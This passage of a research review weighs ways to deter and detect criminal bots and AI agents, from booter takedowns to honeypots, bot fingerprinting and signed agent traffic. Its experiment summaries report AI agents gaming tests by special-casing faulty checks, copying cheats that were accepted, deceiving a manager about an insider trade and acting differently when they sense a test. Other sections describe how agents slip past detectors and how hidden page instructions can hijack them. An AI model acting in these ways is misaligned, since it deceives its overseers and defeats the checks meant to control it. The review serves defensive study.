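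Attacks on countries that didn't enforce the convention increased, however. This displacement, in which offenders move to another place or service after enforcement, means that the fall in the enforcing countries overstates the global benefit. Countries that enforce a treaty fully may also have better police and better-protected networks to begin with. *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, measured attacks by origin instead of target. It estimated that joining the convention cut the attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25 percent. Both data sets are nearly twenty years old and predate most of the booter trade.

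Displacement between services can cancel the benefit of a takedown. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that after a major site for sexual deepfakes closed, while new regulation was approaching, posts and requests increased on the other sites studied and kept growing. Those customers had obvious alternatives. The 2018 booter takedown worked better partly because customers had trouble finding a working alternative, and some of the small services they did find collapsed under the extra demand.

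Removing one seller, or one of a seller's products, would leave intact most of the market on the messaging service Telegram for servers and other infrastructure sold to criminals. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) reports that the most active seller there posted only 3.4 percent of the advertisements, and that 79 percent of active sellers offered more than one kind of service. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports that criminal sites re-form under new names after they are closed, and that many leading offenders live where the local police may not cooperate.

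### Botnets and malware after a takedown

A botnet is harder to remove than a website because seizing its command servers doesn't clean the infected machines. Vu and colleagues cite several examples. Millions of computers still carried Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after defenders had redirected its traffic to servers they controlled. Many home routers were still infected two years after the FBI disrupted VPNFilter. These machines can't do much without instructions, but anyone who finds a way to send them instructions could use them. LockBit, a group that encrypted companies' files for ransom, resurfaced one week after an international police operation in 2024.

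Lumma, a program that steals passwords, made a similar recovery in 2025. In May, Microsoft and several police forces took down about 2,300 domains it used. Microsoft had found Lumma on 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July, it was again targeting about as many accounts as before, according to the security company Trend Micro. Lumma's main developer, who Microsoft says is based in Russia, was still free to rebuild the service.

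### Deterrence or disruption

Disruption, unlike deterrence, stops people who still want to attack. It ends once someone restores the service, while a deterred person might stay away.

Most of the booter evidence suggests that enforcement reduced attacks by disrupting services rather than by deterring people. Sentencing offenders takes no service offline, so it is the clearest test of deterrence, and it had no consistent effect. After takedowns, the drop was often concentrated in the type of attack that a seized booter had specialised in, as expected if its customers had lost their supplier. Attacks recovered as old services returned and new ones opened.

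Some providers seem to have been frightened off. Of the 23 booters that didn't return after December 2022, two had operators who openly gave up and offered the source code for sale or looked for freelance work. A former server manager told Collier and colleagues that the 2018 seizures had persuaded him that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. The seizures probably deterred him more than news of a distant trial would have, because they showed that the police had found his part of the business.

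The adverts didn't shut down any services, so any effect came from persuasion. Collier and colleagues doubt that young people recalculated their chance of arrest. They think the adverts worked by contradicting a common belief among customers that booting was harmless and effectively legal. If so, the same message would have no effect on someone who already knows he is committing a crime.

### From teenagers to states and AI agents

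Booter customers are unusually easy to discourage. Most buy a few attacks and lose interest. They are easy to find and warn because they take little trouble to hide. Only about 3 percent of requests to the seized domains came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

State-backed attackers have less reason to fear police action. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes denial-of-service attacks on at least seven Belarusian news sites in exile, which the sites' staff link to their political coverage. A police advert would not deter an attacker whose own government approves of the attacks. Even the Webstresser takedown, which reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe, had no significant effect in Russia.

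Takedowns can still slow such groups down and deprive them of equipment. In July 2025, police in several countries carried out Operation Eastwood, which disrupted NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods government and company websites with traffic. In *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks*, Álvarez (2025) argues that the group's campaigns are coordinated political pressure and that countries underestimate their cost by treating them as isolated technical incidents. In *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us About Pro-Russian Hacktivist Operations*, CSIS reports that the network around the group has since attacked Denmark and Greenland repeatedly, and expects more attacks.

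The main lesson for stopping criminals who use AI agents is to look for a supplier that many of them share. Vu and colleagues found that ten booters handled 97 percent of the automated requests for attack capacity that reached the seized domains. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a provider of model access. Developers can ban accounts, and the illicit resellers that Britain's cybersecurity agency described in November 2026 would be a natural target for a takedown. Neither measure would cut off access for an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

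AI agents could also shorten the recovery. The nine booters that lost domains in both operations took a median of one hour to get a site working on a newly registered domain. An AI agent can register a domain, copy a website and notify customers without waiting for its operator.

Police can't stop rogue agents by warning customers or closing a criminal market, because rogue agents have neither. Their operator can switch them off, which is much more direct than a takedown, but only after someone notices what they are doing. Ordinary software already has this problem. For months after the seizures, one customer's program kept sending a closed booter requests for three-hour attacks on the same few victims, apparently because its owner hadn't noticed the service was gone. The police warning had no effect because no person was reading the replies.

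## Experiments with warnings and penalties on people and on AI agents

Researchers can choose at random which intruders see a warning, which they can't do with arrests. In the best-known experiments, hackers who saw a warning left sooner than those who didn't, but came back just as often. AI agents have responded strongly to warnings in some experiments and not at all in others, and it is often unclear whether the threat or the rule that came with it changed their behavior.

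### Warning banners on hacked computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with honeypots at an American university. Researchers let hackers break into the computers and randomly chose which ones would then display a legal warning. The first experiment recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The warning significantly shortened visits, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of return visits.

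On return visits, the effect was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth. These computers are more useful for flooding a website with traffic, so intruders may have accepted more risk to use them. A shorter visit can still do harm, since copying a password file takes seconds.

Later experiments looked at how other messages affected what intruders typed. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* that a message about surveillance made intruders less likely to type commands on return visits and during longer first visits. Hattie Jones compared three messages on 295 honeypots at a Chinese university. An appeal to the intruder's conscience reduced the number of commands, but a legal threat and a vague threat both increased it.

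*System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) used the Chinese data to test whether intruders who saw a legal threat acted more cautiously, for example by looking sooner to see who else was logged in. The first command was a check of this general kind in 61 percent of attacks without a banner and 62 percent with the legal threat. Only one of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Some intruders may not have been able to read the message. The most frightened may also have typed nothing, which would have excluded them from the sample.

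*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa and colleagues, 2017) also found no significant effect on whether intruders browsed a computer or changed its file permissions, according to a summary in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. The shorter visits are therefore the best-supported result, and the evidence that a threat changes what intruders do once inside is inconsistent.

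### When the visitor is a program

Many of the visitors in these experiments were probably not people. In the Chinese experiment, intruders got in by guessing passwords, which is usually done by programs, and in 1,070 of the 1,548 break-ins they entered no commands afterwards. A script that collects working passwords for later use, as Mirai did, has no step for reading a warning banner.

Scripts also make warnings look less effective on people than they are. If 70 percent of visits come from scripts that ignore a banner, and the banner persuades half of the people to leave, it changes only 15 percent of all visits.

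An AI agent processes the banner because whatever a server sends back becomes part of the model's input. The facts in the banner may be more useful than the threat. A banner that names the owner might stop a rogue agent that has mistaken a real target for an exercise. Gemini withdrew once it recognised real companies, though Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. A criminal can tell an agent to ignore banners or remove them before the model receives them. Developers also train agents to distrust instructions in outside text, because attackers plant them there. Most of the experiments below put the warning in the agent's own instructions, where it is more likely to work.

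### Stated fines and actual sanctions

In an early experiment from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 made the illegal trade and hid the reason from its manager. Strong prohibitions made the deception less common but did not eliminate it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, so the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

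The objection is even stronger when models play people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime fell as the perceived severity of punishment rose. This suggests the model had learned how people are supposed to react to punishment, but it is weak evidence of how an agent at work would react. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and AI agents in a game in which players contribute to a common fund. When players could punish one another, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents tended to punish the wrong players, including conspicuous contributors.

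Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100 percent.

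Becker's model can explain the recovery but not the initial drop. Adding a possible fine can only make a violation more expensive, unless Gemini had assumed a heavier penalty when the instructions mentioned none. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The experiment raised the chance of an audit and the size of the fine together, so it can't show whether the certainty of a penalty affects these models more than its severity, as it does with people.

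News that another company had been fined had a large effect on some models. Under a milder wording of the rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time without this news and 92 percent with it. Other pressures could be just as strong. With the same wording and fine, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less.

*Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated society in which one AI agent had instructions to create conflict. That agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and typically offended again within an hour of game time. The other agents committed 28 offences when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a shared record made proof certain. In the shared-record condition, the agents' instructions also announced that proof was certain, so the announcement alone may have caused the difference.

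Repeat offending doesn't show that an agent ignored the risk of a penalty, because an agent that weighed the risk correctly would still have reoffended. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost the offender 210. Agents reported only about a third of offences, so the expected loss was about 69 points per act even if every report was proven.

### Announced monitoring

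Several experiments use coding tasks in which one test is wrong, so no honest solution can pass. An agent can report the problem or cheat, usually by writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it requires. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 impossible tasks with different sentences added to its instructions.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
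|---|---:|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript and check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The added sentences did not reduce honest success on the original, solvable tasks. None of them mentioned a penalty, and the plain rule worked at least as well as any announcement of monitoring.

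Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, got a weaker result from a similar announcement. They told five models that a human auditor would review every file change. In 600 runs, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6's cheating rate fell from 97 to 75 percent in an exploratory analysis, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates barely changed. Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the announcement. One was Sonnet 5.5, which had cheated on 22 of Ghosh's tasks, so a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the tasks and the wording.

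In a follow-up, adding a sentence that gave the written specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 runs, across seven models. The original instructions required agents to follow the specification but also made passing every test the condition for acceptance. Much of the cheating may therefore have been a response to conflicting instructions, a problem that threats could not fix.

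Vaguer instructions have had less effect. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a general caution against solutions that would fail on new data reduced cheating by only 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50 percent. *CheatBench* (2026) found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), some cheating continued even under an explicit ban.

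Monitoring also did little to make models more open about their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested models on questions that contained hints. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7 percent of trials normally and in 21.8 percent when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams, where one agent can copy another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents worked on coding tasks with a faulty test, and their instructions forbade cheating. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

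When these agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs.

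Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who later saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, a much smaller change than Okamoto and colleagues found with news of a fined company. One likely reason is that the record in Vaid's experiment still contained working code, which was useful to an agent whose honest solutions kept failing.

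Approval increased cheating even when agents had no earlier cheat to copy. Among lone agents told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this. A teammate's warning about the faulty test worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterward. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent did when it was labeled as accepted.

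Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, each able to read the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted then cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

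Replacing an agent may therefore work better than penalising it, provided that its successor doesn't inherit the method. OpenAI's agents did not meet this condition, because they left keys and messages for later agents to find. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading. Special-casing a test is a much smaller offence than breaking into a company, so the rates may not apply to intrusions.

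### Risk, instructions or a recognised test

An agent may behave better under threat because it weighs the risk of a penalty, because it reads the threat as an instruction, or because it recognises that someone is testing it. Only the first is deterrence in Becker's sense, and it requires the agent to have goals that a penalty can obstruct.

To test whether an agent weighs the risk of being caught and punished, researchers can keep the rule and its wording fixed while varying the chance of detection and the size of the penalty separately. They can also offer a way to act unobserved. Ghosh gave Sonnet a second command line that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. If the model had been avoiding only detection, it should have cheated there. None of the four remaining cheats used that command line, but four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

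Ghosh's rule alone, with no mention of an observer, reduced the cheats from 22 to 1, so Sonnet did not need a threat. A recording notice without the rule still reduced them to 6, either because the model took the risk into account or because it inferred what the operator wanted. Which explanation is correct matters for criminal bots, because their operators will leave the rule out.

It is harder to rule out that the models recognized the test. Only 1 of Ghosh's 570 baseline transcripts contains a remark that the task looked like a test, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models can internally distinguish tests from ordinary use while rarely mentioning it. Researchers therefore need to change whether the model treats the situation as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker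 during evaluations. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in real use had a weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model in use.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead altered the internal activity associated with being tested, without changing the task's wording. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of real work to separate clues in the task from clues in the computer environment. An experiment on tasks like these could distinguish all three explanations by randomly combining a rule, a stated chance of detection, a penalty and a cue about testing. An agent that behaved well only when it thought the task was a test would stop behaving well in real use, whatever penalty the instructions stated.

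## Detecting bots: methods, error rates and measurements

Unlike a warning, a detector works whether or not its target reads a message and cares about it. In laboratory tests in 2026, detectors distinguished AI agents from people almost without error, yet some agents got past every defence that researchers had put on a website. The results differ because the accurate detectors combined many signals and had been trained on the same agents they were tested on, whereas an ordinary website relies on a few standard checks.

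### Network addresses and fingerprints

The easiest signal to check is a visitor's network address. Reputation services list addresses that have sent attacks or that belong to data centres, where few people browse the web. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six AI agents and six older tools to test websites with different defences. ChatGPT Agent mostly connected from addresses that the reputation service identified as belonging to a data centre. But an agent that runs on its user's own computer connects from the user's address and shares its good reputation. Two agents that ran in the cloud connected through residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections, and the service listed at most 2 percent of their addresses as abusive.

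A website can also examine how the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection. The software first sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of the list differ between programs. These details form a TLS fingerprint, named after the encryption protocol, which can expose a script that pretends to be the Chrome browser. The fingerprint is much less useful against an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome, because the greeting is the same as any other Chrome user's.

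A browser fingerprint contains more detail, because code on the page reads the browser's screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and many other settings. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an odd combination for a home computer. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that agents have more similar fingerprints than people do, partly because many agents run on the same few automation libraries. Attempts at disguise can also identify an agent. The stealth mode of the agent Crawl4AI gave its notification permission as "default", which is not a standard value.

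Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, or to recognise a person, from different sets of signals.

| Signals | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---:|
| TLS fingerprint | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Network address and TLS fingerprint | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

All the human visits came from two of the researchers' own laptops, which also ran the local agents. The 99 percent figure shows that the tools differ from one another on those machines, but not how often the classifier would mistake a stranger with an unusual browser for a bot.

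Identifying an agent after the visit is also easier than stopping it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, got past all the defences, including two that each combined several. So did the Claude for Chrome extension when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The free filter from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, even let through simple scraping programs that identified themselves as automated. Fayolle and colleagues think this was because the traffic came from a university with a good reputation.

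### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Current AI agents mostly don't imitate the slow, irregular way people type and move the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and reply to a forum post on a test website. Each agent did 1,000 runs. None of the agents moved the mouse between clicks; the pointer appeared at the next button. Some pasted whole sentences into a field. One agent, Manus, typed with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

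A classifier that used only this behaviour had an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82, mainly because three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier made no mistakes when it used both behaviour and fingerprints.

On a task not seen in training, the score for behaviour alone fell as low as 0.63, although adding the browser fingerprint kept it above 0.93. The combined classifier also needed about a minute to reach its best accuracy, so it would have little behaviour to analyse if a bot tried one stolen password and left. Developers can program bots to pause and move the mouse in curves. Claude for Chrome normally filled in each field all at once, but it typed one key at a time when instructed to.

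Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents. Their own classifier detected all seven. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on those agents. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target AI crawlers, and they have to work on millions of websites without driving customers away. Still, the test shows that a small site with the free controls on has little protection against agents that don't identify themselves.

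### CAPTCHAs and other puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out every picture with a bus. CAPTCHAs still stop simple scripts. In a test by Fayolle and colleagues, all six older tools failed a CAPTCHA called Prosopo. Two benchmarks from 2026 gave different results for AI agents.

*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 percent and GPT-5.4 70 percent, while the weakest model solved 9 percent. Even the best model had trouble with some kinds, such as clicking icons in a given order, which it solved 56 percent of the time. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. People solved 94 percent, and three commercial models solved between 49 and 69 percent. A small open-weight model solved 11 percent at first and 72 percent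 after training on similar puzzles. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the gap between people and agents is probably smaller now.

An attacker whose agent fails can also pay people to do the puzzles. CAPTCHA farms have employed low-paid workers for this purpose for years.

How a visitor solves a puzzle can distinguish bots from people better than the answer does. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found no significant difference between the scores of people and agents on two kinds of CAPTCHA, but the order in which they clicked the tiles reliably distinguished them. Song and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when the test also checked how they had reached the answer. Many commercial checks already work this way. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile usually judge the browser and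 its behaviour without showing the visitor a puzzle.

Another method, proof-of-work, makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads, to make large numbers of visits expensive. Anubis, a program that uses this method, stopped the three simplest scrapers because they could not run its code, but every AI agent got through. A calculation that an ordinary phone can finish in moments also costs far less than the roughly $100 per attempt that would make the criminal campaign in the worked example unprofitable.

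### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of all activity that is in fact malicious. When it is low, even a very accurate detector flags mostly harmless visitors. Suppose a website has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious sessions and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 990 malicious sessions and also 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags are right. In general,

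share of flags that are right = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, t is the share of malicious sessions that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate.

A further check on the flagged sessions helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the detector's. The figures in the table apply when every check has the same error rates and the site acts only on sessions that fail all of them.

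| Checks failed | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Three | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

Adding the second check means missing ten more attacks. In practice, checks are rarely independent. A person with an unusual, privacy-protecting browser may fail both a fingerprint test and Turnstile, since both examine the browser. If 30 percent of the wrongly flagged visitors fail the second check, about 3,000 harmless sessions remain flagged instead of 100, and only a quarter of the flags are right. A site gains more by combining signals with different causes, such as a suspicious network address and an attempt to log in to 50 accounts.

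Automatic blocking after a single check would lock out about ten harmless visitors for every malicious one. That may be acceptable for a bank transfer, where a theft does far more harm than a delay, but hardly for a newspaper article. Staff would also struggle to review the flags by hand. At two minutes each, 10,980 flags would take 366 hours, while the 1,080 that remain after two independent checks would take 36 hours. It is better to respond to the first flag with something mild, such as a slower response or another test, and to block only when different kinds of evidence point to a malicious bot.

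The same detector's flags are much more reliable when attacks are common. Fayolle and colleagues cite a report by Thales, a security vendor, that attributes about 14 percent of web traffic to bad bots. At that base rate, 94 percent of the flags would be right after a single check. A site under a flood of password guessing can therefore block more freely than a company looking for one AI agent among its ordinary visitors.

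A failed CAPTCHA is particularly weak evidence that a visitor is a malicious bot. If 94 percent of people and 70 percent of malicious bots solve the puzzle, almost 60,000 people and 300 malicious bots fail it in the example above, so only about one failure in 200 comes from a malicious bot.

Published tests are mostly too small to establish the false positive rates that a large site needs. Wang and colleagues reported a perfect score, but their test set included only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of their student data. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human sessions would have a one in three chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent human sessions without an error, and the sessions in this study were not all independent because they came from only 56 people.

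### Sequences of actions on a network

Once a bot has broken into a company, detectors have to find it among the activity of employees and their software. Many look for signatures, such as a known malicious file or server address. Others learn what is normal on the network and flag departures from it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts monitoring that applies fixed rules and thresholds to each event with monitoring that remembers earlier events and connects them. Connecting events helps because an administrator may routinely read a password file, but would not routinely read it, log in to six other machines and compress a database within four minutes.

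Connecting events matters because small chances of detection accumulate. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, the attacker has a 12 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. But false alarms accumulate too. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per step, a harmless 20-step job would raise an alarm about 2 percent of the time.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect AI agents to weaken both signatures and behavioural baselines. An agent can write new code for each victim, which leaves no known file to match. Google has found malware, PROMPTFLUX, that was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own source code every hour. An agent can also spread out its actions to stay below alarm thresholds, or use the same tools as a company's own AI maintenance agents.

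This is mostly a forecast, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against it, since the company's alert system detected the intrusion. Those agents apparently made little effort to hide, though. An agent run by a spy would have more reason to work slowly, but it would lose some of the speed that makes agents useful.

Detecting an intrusion doesn't reveal whether AI carried it out, because a command looks the same whether a person, a script or a model issued it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the records of many incidents and is probably more common than any vendor can prove. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a high estimate of how common they are.

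### Honeypots for AI agents

Honeypots largely avoid the base-rate problem. No employee or customer has a reason to log in to a decoy server, so almost any login is suspect. A company can also put decoy files where its own AI agents have no reason to look. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that any agent that opens one has gone beyond its task, whether an attacker hijacked it or it went astray on its own.

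Recognising which intruders are AI agents is harder. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research hid instructions in the text that their decoy servers displayed. One instruction was for a language model to enter a particular command before continuing its task. An ordinary script can't understand such a request, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov classed an intruder that obeyed the instruction as a potential agent, and one that also replied quickly as a confirmed agent.

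In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person who had followed the instructions. By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the same agent counts for early 2026, when attempts had passed 21 million.

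These numbers are too small to support more than tentative conclusions. A test with a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about 21 false detections in 21 million attempts, more than the 14 potential agents, so the timing check matters. According to the dashboard, the 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

Many agents could also have escaped notice. The decoys imitated poorly protected servers on the open internet, which mainly attract indiscriminate scanning. The method also misses any agent that ignores the hidden message. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found such messages unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, which may also take them as a sign of a trap. The count could therefore stay flat while attacks by agents increase. The count also predates the surge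 that government agencies reported in the autumn of 2026.

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that request identifying information in exchange for something the agent is seeking, without trying to take over the agent. One decoy offers the keys to a company's servers, but first requires the agent to name the AI model it runs on and write a short record of the planned change. In tests with three such decoys, agents gave their true model name in 89 percent of runs, although about a third of runs also included a false name. If the name was missing or obviously not the agent's own, a classifier compared the writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs, depending on the decoy.

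Other tests identified the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Some harnesses mask part of a password before the model reads it. If an agent then tries to log in with the masked password, the way it was shortened helps to identify the harness. Tests of this kind identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the models, but their writing still did.

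The researchers launched all of these attacks themselves, so the accuracy against real criminals is unknown. A criminal could have another model rewrite the text, or teach the agent to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that recognised 97 percent of common open-source honeypots with a list of clues and 19 percent without it. Attackers have also used honeypots against their owners by sending the honeypots the web addresses of legitimate security companies, which other defenders then blocked.

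Identifying the model behind a bot doesn't identify the bot's operator, because many customers use the same model. But unless the model is open-weight, investigators who identify it could learn which developer may hold the operator's account records.

### From "human or bot" to "permitted or harmful"

CAPTCHAs are designed to admit people and block programs, but most website operators want search engines to visit. Administrators could handle this by keeping a short list of welcome bots and blocking the rest. AI agents have made such a list much harder to maintain, because the same agent can book a train ticket for a customer and buy up concert tickets for a reseller, with the same fingerprint and mouse behaviour. A shop that blocks all agents and admits all humans turns away customers who use agents and still lets in human thieves.

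Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a person or an agent is acting, whether the agent is within its authorised limits, and whether its behaviour is malicious. Fingerprints help mainly with the first question. Authorisation depends on what the site's owner and the agent's user have allowed, and malice usually shows only in what the agent does, such as testing stolen passwords. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third among priorities for AI security. Several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, including Irregular, whose test exercises led to many of the 2026 break-ins.

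A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages bots should leave alone, but bots can ignore it. In the test by Fayolle and colleagues, the file stopped only one of the 12 tools, a scraper that obeys such files by default.

### Signed agent traffic

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to let bots prove who runs them. The operator keeps a secret cryptographic key and uses it to sign part of each request. The website checks the signature against a public key that the operator publishes. An impostor can copy a well-known bot's name but can't produce its signature without the secret key. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

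A valid signature identifies who sent a request but doesn't show that the request is harmless. A missing signature proves very little, since people don't sign their requests either, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as non-participants. A criminal can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person.

Signing can still narrow the search for malicious agents. Suppose a site receives 50,000 sessions from harmless agents and 1,000 from malicious ones, so about 2 percent of agent sessions are malicious. If nine in ten harmless sessions are signed and no malicious ones are, the malicious share of unsigned agent sessions is about 17 percent. The site still needs a detector to tell unsigned agents from people, but when it suspects an unsigned agent of being malicious, it will be right more often.

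So far, agents have gained little by identifying themselves. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which was listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably easy to block because it identified itself. Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely but let OpenClaw through. Perplexity got its shopping agent past Amazon's block by not identifying it. Operators will have little reason to sign their agents' requests unless websites give signed agents something in return, such as access without puzzles.

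Signatures may be most useful for rogue agents, whose operators usually don't want to hide. The Philadelphia police received a false murder tip and learned 81 days later that it had come from Claude. If the request had carried Anthropic's signature and the police system had recorded it, the police could have called the company the same day. This would have shortened the search for the tip's source, though it would not have prevented the tip.

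Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to adopt verifiable IDs for agents. This could work better for a water utility than for an online shop, because the utility can refuse any agent without an ID. Even there, a criminal could steal a legitimate agent's credentials, or obtain an ID if the identity check behind it is weak.

Being recognisable also exposes honest agents to hostile websites. *A Whole New World* describes how a site could recognise an AI agent and show it a different page from the one people see, with hidden instructions meant to hijack it. A signature would make such agents easier to recognise, although sites can often recognise them by their fingerprints already.

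### Privacy, disabled users and harmless automation

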